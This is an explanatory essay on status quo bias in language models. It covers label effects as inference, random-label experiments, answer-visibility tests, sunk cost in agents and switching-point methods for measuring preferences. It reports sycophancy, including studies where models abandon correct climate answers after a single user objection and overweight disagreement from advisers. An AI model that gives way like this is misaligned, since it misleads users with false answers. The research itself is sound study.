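The word "current" may give a model information about an option, even when the rest of its description stays the same. Somebody probably chose the existing supplier for a reason, and switching may cost money or take time. A user who has kept a subscription for two years probably likes it. A model that favors the existing option for these reasons is drawing an inference from the prompt, much as a new employee would, and its preference isn't necessarily a mistake.

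On this view, the published label effects may be real, and balancing order and wording should not remove them. They should disappear only when the prompt makes clear that the label carries no information about which option is better and that switching itself has no downside.

### What the label is worth as evidence

Suppose a model has to judge which of two phone plans, A and B, suits a customer better, and finds nothing in the descriptions to separate them. The customer is on A. If customers pick the better of two plans 70% of the time, then:

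P(A is better, given that she is on A) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

The even choice becomes 70:30 in favour of the existing plan. If the phone company assigned the plan at random, she is equally likely to be on A whether A is better or worse, so 0.7 and 0.3 both become 0.5 and the choice stays at 50:50. A model that considers both histories equally likely should arrive at 60:40.

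Other evidence can still outweigh the label, which multiplies the odds in favour of A by 70/30, or about 2.3. If the descriptions alone give B a 60% chance of being the better plan, the label raises A's chance from 40% to 61%, making A the better choice. If they give B an 80% chance, the label raises A's chance to only 37%, and the customer should switch.

Forced choices exaggerate the effect of this kind of inference. Suppose the plan labeled as current is the better one 70% of the time. A model that always picks the plan more likely to be better will pick A whenever A is current and B whenever B is current, which is a label effect of 100 points. The effect would be the same if the current plan were better only 51% of the time, so a large label effect between near-equal options is not a sign that a model overrates the label. If a tester instead asked for the probability that A is better,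 the model would answer 70% when A is current and 30% when B is current, a difference of 40 points.

A long-standing arrangement may have less evidence behind it than its age suggests. If a contract has been renewed ten times but nobody has compared suppliers since the first year, only the original choice counts as evidence for the supplier. This matters when a company lets agents handle renewals. An agent that keeps a supplier only because earlier agents did gives the next agent no new evidence for keeping it.

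### When switching costs something

Suppose B is worth 5 more than A to the customer, and switching costs 8. If she is on A, she should stay there, because switching would leave her 3 worse off. She should also stay on B if she is already on it. A model that got both decisions right would show a label effect of 100 points.

A switching cost justifies staying with A only if it is larger than the gain from switching. If switching costs 8 and B is worth 9 more, she should switch, and a model that still recommends A is making a mistake. The right answer also depends on how long she will keep the plan. If the gain is 5 a year and the one-off cost is 8, she recovers the cost after about 19 months.

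When a question doesn't state the cost of switching, as Goel's subscription test didn't, the model has to guess it, and zero would often be a bad guess.

### Defaults as implied recommendations

People seem to treat defaults as information. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, where the choice of default has large effects. It concludes that defaults work partly because they can reveal the attitudes of the policymakers who set them. For example, a government that registers everyone as a donor unless they object appears to favour donation. Effort, loss aversion and other causes may also contribute.

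*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered replication with 602 Americans, added a control condition with no default. Participants still inferred the attitudes of whoever had designed the choice. They also saw a default of not enrolling as closer to no default than a default of enrolling was.

Both findings make the neutral condition harder to interpret in tests of models. A prompt with no label may still carry information, and there may be a good reason for two labels to shift choices by different amounts from that baseline. "Automatically enrolled" suggests that somebody made a decision, while "not enrolled" may only mean that nobody has decided yet. If a label adds 25 points to one option and 5 to the other, the model may be responding sensibly to this difference in meaning.

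The value of an implied recommendation depends on who makes it. A customer might trust a default set by a pension regulator and distrust one set by a travel website that earns a commission on the preselected insurance. A model that treats defaults as evidence should make the same distinction and sometimes lean away from the default, unlike a model that simply favours whatever is in place.

### Jhang's test with random labels

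A preregistered experiment by Jhang tests how much of the effect remains when the label carries no information and switching costs nothing. It uses 32 everyday decisions, including some about software settings, insurance add-ons and subscriptions. In each, a person is registering for something or setting it up, and if money is involved, they have not paid yet.

The model gives the probability, from 0 to 100%, that one of the two options (the target, T) is better for this person than the other (O). Every decision has seven versions. One is neutral, and the other six add one of these cues, placed on T in one version and on O in another:

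- **Status quo label:** the person currently uses this option, which was assigned at random.
- **Default:** the form has this option filled in already, and the setting was random.
- **Informed advice:** an independent adviser who has reviewed the person's circumstances recommends this option.

For each cue, Jhang calculates the effect as

E = y(cue on T) − y(cue on O)

where y is the probability that T is better. If the model answers 52% with the label on T and 48% with the label on O, E is 4 points. A model that assumed the person had a 70% chance of picking the better option would score 40. A negative value means a lean towards change. Jhang set 5 points in advance as the smallest effect of interest, and published the plan on 22 October 2026, before the main runs.

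The experiment covers six configurations, meaning a model together with its settings: OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and gpt-oss-120b, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the small open model Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort. An appendix gives these average effects in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the two random cues:

| Configuration | Random status quo label | Random default | Informed advice |
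|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.0) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 49.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 (−1.3 to 1.8) | −1.4 (−3.1 to 0.2) | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.6 (−9.7 to 6.6) | −0.5 (−8.9 to 6.6) | 64.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −1.1 (−7.6 to 5.5) | 1.5 (−3.2 to 6.6) | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | −0.5 (−1.6 to 0.2) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 65.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 0.6 (0.0 to 1.9) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 71.9 |

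The averages for the random cues are all within 2 points of zero. Qwen3-8B's intervals are wide partly because its answers are unstable. When asked the same question twice, it gave the same number in 10 of 28 cases, compared with 24 of 28 for gpt-6.1-sol.

Jhang preregistered twelve confirmatory tests for this experiment and found no effect in any of them. Three tested the effect of the status quo label, five tested the effect of the default, and four tested whether a different answer format changed either effect. The status quo tests covered only gpt-6.1-sol and the two Gemini settings. Simulations based on pilot data had suggested that such a test would be too weak for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3-8B served only as a descriptive comparison.

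Advice, by contrast, moved the answers by 50 to 72 points. In an otherwise even choice, a 50-point effect means answers of 75% and 25%, which would fit an adviser who is right three times out of four. So the models did use an added sentence when it contained relevant information.

In the other answer format, the model gave five estimates with weights, and the program averaged them. With this format, gpt-oss-120b had a label effect of 4.0 points (1.0 to 7.0) and a default effect of 4.6 points (0.4 to 8.7). Both intervals exclude zero, but neither effect was among the confirmatory tests. There are 24 such intervals across six configurations, two cues and two formats, so about one would exclude zero by chance. The same format cut this model's advice effect from 50 points to 27. The format may have made gpt-oss-120b slightly more sensitive to a meaningless cue while making it much less sensitive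 to useful advice, which would be worth testing separately.

### How much the result can support

The study is a single-author preprint, and its abstract still describes an earlier stage with three configurations. More importantly, Jhang did not run an equivalence test, which would check whether the effect is smaller than 5 points in either direction. Failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none. The intervals for gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini lie well within 5 points of zero, so a larger average effect on decisions like these seems unlikely for those models. For Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b, the data do not rule one out.

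Three configurations have intervals of exactly zero because, for each of the 32 decisions, they gave the same probability whichever option the form had filled in. These intervals overstate the certainty, since finding no change in 32 decisions is still compatible with a change in up to about 9% of similar decisions. If the default moved the probability by 50 points in each of those, the average effect would be 4.5 points.

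The task may also make it too easy to give a neutral answer. The model judges what is better for someone else and never has to choose. If it finds the options equal, it can answer 50% with or without the label, so it doesn't need the label to decide between them. In the neutral condition, gpt-6.1-sol's direct answers averaged 51%, which is consistent with many answers of 50%, though other mixes of answers could produce the same average.

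The order of the options is a smaller problem. T came first in 17 decisions and second in 15, and the order within each decision never changed. Keeping the order fixed keeps position bias out of the label effect, but it also means the experiment cannot show whether a label has more influence when its option comes first.

A sceptic could also object that a model told the current option was assigned at random may take this as a hint to ignore the label, which ordinary users don't give. The experiment doesn't include a version that uses the same label without explaining where it came from. If that version had produced a 30-point effect on the same decisions, the inference view would have strong support. Without it, the result shows that several models disregard labels they know to be random, but not that ordinary labels work by conveying information.

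Jhang made this kind of comparison for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. The models estimated quantities after seeing a number that came either from a random generator or from a source described as reliable. On a scale where 0 means the number had no influence and 1 means the estimate moved fully with it, gpt-6.1-sol scored −0.03 for random numbers and 0.43 for the same numbers from the reliable source. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.02 and 0.49. Gemini at high effort scored close to zero for both, possibly because it already knew many of the answers. So at least two models can give the same number more weight when its source is described as reliable.

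Results from a different task are less favourable to the inference view. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) put seven models in a game about a shared resource, with a suggested answer already filled in. On average, models chose each of the six suggested values more often than they did without the suggestion, including the value associated with the collapse of the resource, although models varied widely on that value. Results in a second game were more mixed.

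Following the suggestion could still be reasonable if the other players see it too, because it then helps predict what they will do. A player who expects everyone else to overuse the resource has little reason to hold back. But this reasoning doesn't apply if only one player sees the suggested number, so a tester could distinguish it from status quo bias by stating in the prompt who else has seen the number.

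### Which published effects could be inference?

Some published effects are small enough to be reasonable. In the safety budget study, GPT-4 had the largest label effect, with odds of 2.5 to 1 for the current split over any other single split. An adviser with modest trust in earlier officials would reach the same odds by assuming that they pick the best of four splits 45% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. It is less clear why a respondent whose assigned belief favours highway safety should defer to officials who may have had other priorities, since the officials' choice is better evidence of what works than of what the respondent cares about.

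For the climate policies, the reported odds ratio was 7.5. Suppose a model's rate of support matches the probability it gives to a policy being worthwhile, and that governments judge each policy correctly with probability p. If they have considered and rejected every policy that is not in force, then the existing policies gain by the factor p / (1 − p) and the new ones lose by the same factor:

(p / (1 − p))² = 7.5, so p = 73%

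But a new policy may simply be one that no government has considered. In that case, only the existing policies gain, the square drops out, and p has to be 88%. So whether the effect is reasonable depends heavily on what the model assumes about policies that do not exist yet. Repeal may also have drawbacks of its own, since people and firms will have adapted to the law.

In the online grocery, an agent might keep the preselected product because it supposes that the shop preselects popular products, and because changing the selection takes an extra click. Both reasons are weak, but keeping the product may have cost the household nothing. A tester could gradually lower the price of the other carton of milk. The popularity of the preselected brand might justify turning down a saving of 5 cents, but it would be much harder to justify turning down a saving of a dollar on the same milk.

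The information in the label best explains a model's preference when the label describes the user's own experience, as with the electric-car owners. A user's objection can similarly be evidence that an answer was wrong. Information explains least in the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, where models leaned towards change even though switching costs and past choices are both reasons to stay. A defender of this view could reply that the management setting hinted at a problem with the existing option. But the view could then explain a lean in either direction after the fact, so it needs to predict the direction in advance.

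### A design that leaves only bias

A tester can make such a prediction possible by stating how good the evidence is. The tester might write in the prompt that customers in this market pick the better plan 70%, 50% or 30% of the time. The 30% figure is realistic if a low headline price hides fees. This table shows the probability each of two invented models assigns to the current plan being better when the descriptions favour neither plan. Both models draw an inference from the stated percentage, but the second also has a bias that multiplies the current plan's odds by 1.5.

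| Customers pick the better plan | Inference only | Inference and bias |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 70% | 78% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 60% |
| 30% of the time | 30% | 39% |

In the 70% version, inference and bias both favour the current plan, so only the exact probability the model gives can distinguish them. In the 30% version, inference favours the other plan while bias still favours the current one. A model whose bias tripled the odds for the current plan would give it a 56% chance of being better and recommend keeping it, even though it is probably worse.

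Current models can easily do the arithmetic. When Jhang gave the six configurations explicit probabilities to combine, their direct answers were off by about 0.02 points at most. However, a model may treat a prompt full of percentages as a maths exercise and answer differently than it would in an ordinary conversation.

The tester should therefore add versions without numbers. In one, the phone company put customers with surnames from A to M on one plan and everyone else on the other, which makes the label uninformative without calling it random. Another leaves out how the customer got her plan. If the label effect appears only when the origin is unstated, the model was probably inferring something from the label. If the effect is just as large in the surname version, past choices cannot explain it.

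Both versions should say that switching is free, and a separate set of prompts can test how the model responds to costs. In that set, the tester states a switching cost of 8 and a known gain, then raises the gain until the model recommends switching. A model that weighs only the cost against the gain will recommend switching once the gain passes 8. If it doesn't do so until the gain passes 12, regardless of which plan is current or listed first, it is favoring the existing plan by an extra 4 that neither the cost nor the evidence can justify.

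## When the existing choice is the model's own earlier answer

In the tests described so far, the tester decides which option is the existing one, but an agent on a long task creates its own status quo. It may pick a supplier early on and still have that choice in its context when a better offer arrives. Keeping the supplier doesn't prove bias, because the agent may have judged it better the first time and still think so. The 1988 airline question raised the same problem, since students who kept their first fleet may have done so because they liked it.

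Suppose a model compares two suppliers in each of 100 cases. In half of them it picks A 90% of the time, and in the other half it picks B 90% of the time. If the tester asks each question twice in independent calls, the model repeats its first answer in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, even though the second call doesn't include the first answer. So if the tester leaves the first answer in the context and the model keeps it 82% of the time, that isn't evidence of status quo bias.

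### Showing, hiding and reattributing the answer

To fix this, the tester asks the question again in two versions, one that shows the earlier answer and one that hides it. If the model in the example repeats its answer 95% of the time when it can see it and 82% when it can't, seeing the answer accounts for 13 percentage points. A third version shows the same answer but attributes it to someone else, to test whether it matters whose answer it is.

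The hidden version serves as the neutral condition. A label swap is harder to arrange because the tester doesn't control which option the model picks. The tester can write an invented answer into the transcript, but some systems block this. Xiao and Yu (2026) had to leave Anthropic's Fable 5 out of one experiment in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* because its safety layer filters out fabricated tool histories.

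By sampling the same prompt repeatedly, a tester can vary which option is labelled as the model's earlier answer without fabricating one. At temperature 1, a model that picks A 60% of the time chooses A in some calls and B in others, and only chance decides which, because the prompt is the same. The tester can continue both kinds of conversation, keeping only the final answer in the context. If the model then picks A 90% of the time after choosing A and 30% after choosing B, the label effect is 60 percentage points, and a better first judgement cannot explain it. This works only for questions on which the model is fairly undecided.

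### A model that sees its own answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used the show-or-hide method, mainly on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. The model first chose between two latitudes for a city, one correct and the other 50% higher or lower. It chose correctly about three quarters of the time.

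A second prompt repeated the question and either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice presented as coming from another language model, whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. The combinations produced 36 versions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions with each at temperature 1. This table shows how often it changed its first answer. The 12% is calculated from the other figures.

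| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees with the first answer | near 0% | 0% |
| Disagrees with the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The first row gives the cleanest measure of the effect of visibility, because nothing new happens between the two prompts. Gemma repeated about 88% of its answers when it couldn't see them and all of them when it could, a difference of about 12 points. Most of the 19-point gap between the averages comes from the third row, where Gemma changed its answer less than half as often when the answer was visible.

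GPT-4o, tested on a harder version of the task, showed a larger effect without advice. It changed 35.2% of its earlier answers when they were hidden and 0.7% when they were visible.

Kumaran and colleagues also calculated the model's confidence from its adjusted token probabilities for the letters "a" and "b". Seeing the first answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by an average of 21 percentage points. When the answer was hidden and Gemma received no advice, its confidence was almost exactly what the evidence justified. However, a habit of repeating the earlier letter would also raise this measure of confidence.

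To test for copying, the researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own answers 8.8% of the time, so it was not copying blindly. But it kept about a quarter of the wrong answers on a task it could do almost perfectly, perhaps partly because the adviser sometimes endorsed them. A weak tendency to repeat an earlier answer might matter more on a harder question, such as one about latitude.

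In another experiment, the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. The effect disappeared: the model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model favours an answer only if it is its own. However, the new prompt also included a sentence saying that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and the original prompt had no such sentence about Gemma. A stricter test would include it in both prompts. Even so, the result is hard to explain if models are drawn to any answer already in the context.

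A model can reasonably trust its earlier answer if that answer sums up work it can no longer see. This hardly applies to Gemma, which answered immediately and could work out the same answer again from the question. It may apply to o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before answering. It changed 18.1% of its answers when they were visible and 42.6% when they were hidden.

### Why the same model gives way to an objection

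GPT-4o almost never changed its visible answers without advice, but it changed 83.8% of them when the adviser disagreed. Some of this switching is sensible, since an accurate adviser is worth following. On a question with two options, a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

Gemma switched far too readily. An adviser with 50% accuracy is only guessing, so its disagreement shouldn't affect Gemma's confidence. Yet when Gemma's first answer was hidden, it usually followed such an adviser unless Gemma's own confidence was above 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%. On average, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while agreement moved it only 1.1 times as far.

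A model can therefore be both stubborn and easily swayed. Suppose it gives its first answer a 65% chance of being right. Seeing the answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 4, and an objection divides them by 8. The model's confidence in its first answer is then:

| | Answer hidden | Answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| No objection | 65% | 88% |
| Objection | 19% | 48% |

When nothing challenges its first answer, this model becomes more confident in it than it should be. After an objection, seeing that answer still makes the model more likely to keep it, but the probability doesn't stay above 50%.

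allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026) describes an experiment, reported by UNESCO and University College London (UCL), in which researchers acting as users disputed correct climate answers from 15 models. They first simply disagreed, then posed as experts and cited made-up evidence. All 15 models gave in to some extent. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, puts the fall in accuracy at 31 to 35 percentage points.

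About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement, so the first objection accounted for roughly 25 to 28 points of the overall fall. Eight in ten is the share of changed answers, not of all correct answers; losing that many correct answers would not fit the overall fall. Heath (2026) writes in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that every model gave up on providing correct answers after repeated prompting, which suggests a more complete collapse than the figures do.

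The objection mattered more than who the user was. According to a Russian account, *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), users first introduced themselves as climate scientists, policy advisers or sceptics, which alone did not change accuracy. In most cases where a model gave way, an objection such as "I don't think that's right" was enough. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly found that models did not retreat from the scientific consensus when users signalled doubt, although for some models this robustness failed in later turns or on other subjects.

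The press accounts mention no control in which the user replied without objecting. Because the researchers challenged only correct answers, any random change would have counted as giving way. Random changes probably explain little of the UNESCO–UCL result if the earlier answers stayed in the conversation, since Gemma and GPT-4o almost never changed a visible answer without advice. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes that an earlier study's five-turn experiment also lacked a "pressure-free replay". *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) did include neutral users. It gave models the same evidence on climate claims with and without a user who disputed it, and some failures appeared only when the user did.

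A model that drops its earlier answer may be agreeing with the user, which researchers call sycophancy, rather than showing a preference for change. Kumaran and colleagues used another model as the adviser, so Gemma's overreaction to disagreement does not depend on pleasing the user. They suggest that training on human ratings may make models too deferential to both users and other agents. But a model that was simply deferential would also give too much weight to agreement, and Gemma hardly did that.

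### Agents that keep to an earlier plan

When the earlier answer is a plan, a model may also stick with it because of the sunk-cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because of what one has already put into it. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), players try to fill nets while better offers appear, and persistence counts as a bias only beyond the point where switching would be best. GPT-5 persisted more than people did and filled fewer nets, although it chose the best offer just as efficiently once it switched. The offers came in random order, so GPT-5 was not just choosing the first in the list. But players have already worked on their current goal, so GPT-5 may have persisted to avoid losing that work rather than because it preferred the existing goal.

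Direct tests of sunk cost have found little or no effect on models' choices. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) told gpt-oss-120B about money already spent on a project with poor prospects. This had no effect in any version of the test, whereas the effect in people was about 35 points. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, an AI decision model, which rejected further investment in all 2,000 responses. But the probability it assigned to investing rose by about 5 to 9 points when money had already been spent, which a count of its choices would not show.

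Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested whether a model treats its own earlier decision differently from someone else's. OpenAI's o4-mini played a financial executive who gave $10 million to one of two company divisions and later divided another $20 million between them. In a second condition, a predecessor had made the first investment, in a division picked at random. When the chosen division had done badly, o4-mini gave it $4.65 million of the $20 million if o4-mini had made the first investment and $5.18 million if the predecessor had.

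The difference is small and in the opposite direction from what we would expect if the model were attached to its earlier choice. The selection problem does not explain it either, because a model that had picked the better-looking division itself should, if anything, have given that division more. But the conditions also differed in what the model read about the executive. The executive who had made the first choice was told that senior management was watching and that the job depended on sound judgement, which may have made o4-mini quicker to cut its losses. The other executive was a newcomer, hired because management was unhappy with the earlier R&D leadership.

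In a later experiment, the same model gave an average of 69% of the money to a failing division. The model was playing an executive who had championed the division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, was getting divorced and had a child's college fees to pay. The options alone gave this character a reason to support the division, so the result is poor evidence of status quo bias.

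Xiao and Yu separated the effect of a failed plan from the effect of a long context. They gave search agents a history of ten steps down a dead end and allowed them 12 more searches or document openings to answer a question. Other agents got either a neutral history of the same structure and length or no history. They counted an agent as having switched if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from a productive line of inquiry.

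Qwen3-Next's switching rate was 63.5 percentage points lower after the dead end than after the neutral history. For the other eight models, the drop was between 0 and 17.4 points. Opus 5's rate dropped 15 points, so it still switched about 85% of the time. The length of the history explained little of these drops, since the neutral history lowered the switching rate only for Qwen3-Next, by 13 points.

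Describing the failed work as someone else's made no detectable difference. This conflicts with Gemma's tendency to stick with its own answers, but the agents had not done the work described as theirs, and the models and tasks were different. The result makes an agent's preference for its own plan a less likely cause of the drop. A simpler explanation is that the many names and search terms in the dead-end history lead the agent to similar searches. A tester could check this by putting the same terms into a background note that describes no failed work.

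| Test | Sunk cost | Text already in the context | Agreement with a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | little effort to protect | separated by attributing the answer to another model | separated by the version with no advice |
| *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* | not separated | not separated | no user defends the current goal |
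| Barkett and colleagues, first experiment | same sum already spent in both conditions | earlier investment described in both conditions | nobody recommends a division |
| Xiao and Yu | not separated from the dead end's wording | length separated, wording not | no user defends the dead end |

No test in the table combines a better offer, a plan the model actually chose, and controls for both spent effort and visible text. The game with the nets could combine most of these. After a player has chosen a goal, the tester would start a fresh call that shows the state of the nets but not who chose the goal. The tester would compare this with calls that attribute the goal to the model or to another player. In half of the games, the tester would make the better offer before any work had begun.

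Hiding an agent's plan is useful in a test but would be a poor way to make the agent less persistent. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) removed the stored record of an agent's commitments while it played interactive games, and the agent went from never abandoning its plan to always abandoning it. Only two runs without the record produced a usable measurement, but the result is unsurprising, since an agent needs some record of a plan to follow it.

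## What a difference in choices shows about a model's preferences

A tester can balance the order of the options and the meaning of "yes" and "no", state that a lottery picked the current option, and make switching free. If the label still changes the model's choices, then position bias, yes–no bias and sensible inference no longer explain it. But such a clean label effect has at least four possible readings:

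- **Continuity:** the model ranks an option higher because it is already in place.
- **Tie-breaking:** the model finds the options about equal and uses the label to pick one.
- **Prediction:** the model gives the answer it expects a person to give, and people tend to keep what they have.
- **Wording:** the words in the prompt shift the answer, and there is no stable ranking behind it.

All four readings produce status quo bias, defined as a difference in choices, but only continuity is a preference for the existing option in the ordinary sense. The readings predict different behaviour outside the original test, so a tester can tell them apart by changing the prompt.

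Suppose a model works as an agent for an office and has to choose between two data-storage firms, A and B. A lottery made A the supplier yesterday, the office hasn't stored anything yet, and changing firms costs nothing. B offers a monthly discount, which the tester can raise or lower. This table shows what each reading predicts:

| Reading | B's discount grows | Same facts in new words | Model plays a different person |
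|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | keeps A until the discount passes a definite amount | the amount stays about the same | the model's own ranking may still show through |
| Tie-breaking | drops A as soon as B is clearly better | little change | little change, unless the person sees a clear difference between the firms |
| Prediction | keeps A for as long as that person would | little change | the label effect follows the person's habits, and reverses for someone who likes novelty |
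| Wording | no consistent switching point | the label effect changes size or direction | changes without a clear pattern |

A model may fit more than one row. For example, it might predict human answers when it plays an office manager but use the label to break ties when it answers as itself.

### Finding the point at which the model switches

The switching-point test measures how much the label is worth. The tester improves the alternative step by step until the model picks it half the time, averaged over both orders of the options. Suppose supplier B needs a discount of $100 a month to reach that point in the neutral condition. If B needs $112 when A is the current supplier, the label on A is worth $12 a month to the model. If B needs only $88 when it is the current supplier, the label is worth the same on B.

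The tester should use independent calls for each discount amount, because a model that sees the discount rise within one conversation may respond to the trend. The tester should also avoid placing the expected switch at a round number, because the model may switch there just because the number is round.

The switching point separates the size of the label's effect from the sharpness of the model's choices. A logistic curve can describe both:

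share choosing B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − d*) / w))

Here d is the discount, d* is the switching point, and w sets how gradually the model moves from A to B. Two hypothetical models both switch at $100 without a label, $112 with the label on A and $88 with the label on B, but w is 10 for the first model and 2 for the second. At a discount of $100, moving the label from A to B raises B's share from 23% to 77% in the first model and from almost 0% to almost 100% in the second. An ordinary label swap would therefore give label effects of 54 and nearly 100 percentage points, although the label is worth $12 to both models.

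Tie-breaking can also move the switching point a little, because a model may treat a whole range of discounts as equally good:

| Invented model | Label on A | Neutral condition | Label on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values continuity | 112 | 100 | 88 |
| Breaks ties | 102 | between 98 and 102, the answer depends on order | 98 |

At a discount of $110, the tie-breaking model chooses B whichever firm is current, while the model that values continuity still keeps A if A is current. At $150, both models choose B every time, so a test that offers only a much better alternative can't distinguish them. The tester needs to try several discounts just outside the range where the neutral answers vary.

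A shift of $12 would rule out simple tie-breaking in this example, but a model that predicts human choices could produce the same shift. The tester would therefore repeat the test with different people in the prompt, such as a manager who changes suppliers every year for variety. If the model is predicting that manager's choices, B might need a discount of only $90 to displace A. To test whether the wording causes the shift, the tester would replace "current supplier" with phrases such as "the supplier in place". The switching points would suggest a stable value if they were close together, such as 112, 111 and 113, but not if they varied as much as 125, 97 and 108, even though those average 110.

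If the shift persists through all these changes, it is reasonable to say that the model values continuity. Whether this is a mistake depends on whose interests the model serves. An office that dislikes change might want its agent to turn down a slightly better offer, but because of the lottery in this example, the office has no history to protect. The agent would be giving up $12 a month for continuity that its employer probably doesn't care about.

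### Preferences when the answer depends on the order

Researchers who study models' preferences more generally have to decide how to interpret a model that picks "A" whichever option has that label. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) count such answers as indifference. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". They generally sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1, showed each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picks "A" chooses each outcome half the time.

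They turned these shares into a scale of value with a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the value of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the means into a probability. If x's mean is 1 point above y's and both standard deviations are 1, x has a 76% chance of being chosen over y. If pooling gives 50%, the equation implies that the two means are equal.

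Averaging over the two orders can make noise look like a preference. Suppose a model picks whichever option comes first, apart from an occasional random slip. In ten calls with x first, it picks x every time. In ten calls with y first, it slips twice and picks x. The pooled share for x is 60%, which counts as a mild preference under the equation. A model that weighed the content and chose x 60% of the time in either order would get the same score, so a status quo study should report each order separately as well as the average.

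Mazeika and colleagues have two replies to this objection. First, they fitted the scale to some comparisons and used it to predict others. Pooling both orders made the predictions markedly more accurate for a wide range of models. Random slips in one pair would not help predict the answer to another, so the scale as a whole must capture something the model does consistently. Second, the largest models produced preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, in less than 1% of triples. Choices made by tossing a coin would produce them in a quarter of triples.

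Their second reply is a small switching-point test. GPT-4o had to choose between a car and a sum of money:

| Money offered | Car listed second | Car listed first | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | car | car | prefers the car |
| $3,000 | money (A) | car (A) | indifferent |
| $10,000 | money | money | prefers the money |

GPT-4o defaulted to "A" only at the middle price. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have learned to express indifference by always picking "A" when they have to choose. They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet similarly favoured "B" when it had no clear preference.

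The evidence supports pooling the orders, but it doesn't require a learned strategy. A constant pull towards "A" would give the same table, because it would decide close calls and be outweighed by large differences in value. The two explanations lead to different predictions for an offer of $3,300. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $3,300 over the car in both orders. If it still picked "A" both times, it would be treating both amounts as equal to the car while presumably preferring $3,300 to $3,000. That would mean it is undecided over a range of amounts rather than truly indifferent, and a status quo label would have the most influence within that range.

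Pooling also cannot show whether a preference persists when the model may decline to state one. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choices imply a trade of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Yet GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair of countries when Khan and colleagues offered it that answer. The ranking may be consistent even if it is largely made up of leanings that appear only when the model has to choose.

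Wording does not seem to explain models' choices in general. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still ranked outcomes in much the same way. However, the study did not vary a status quo label, and a model with a stable ranking of outcomes could still respond erratically to the word "current". The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier.

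The study also measured switching points over time by offering models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. It fitted a logistic curve to find the later sum that a model treated as equal to $1,000 now. Mazeika and colleagues left models without a consistent curve out of the main analysis. A status quo study should report how many models it drops for this reason, because those models best fit the explanation that wording drives the choices.

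### Comparing what models say with what they do

If a model values continuity, its answers should express that preference, and it should also choose continuity when that means giving something up. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, made this kind of comparison between stated preferences and choices for conversation topics. They were looking for ways to measure the welfare of AI systems, assuming such systems might have any. Their method also works if "preference" means only a stable tendency to choose.

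The researchers first asked each of three Claude models 300 times what it would like to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding, while Sonnet 3.7 more often named AI, creativity and language. Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room held letters on the topics the model had named, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. The researchers shuffled the rooms between sessions.

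In some sessions, the rooms cost or paid coins. The favourite room cost ten times as much as the room with criticism, or paid a tenth as much. This table shows the average share of letters that each model read in its favourite room, where an even spread would give 25%:

| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
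| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
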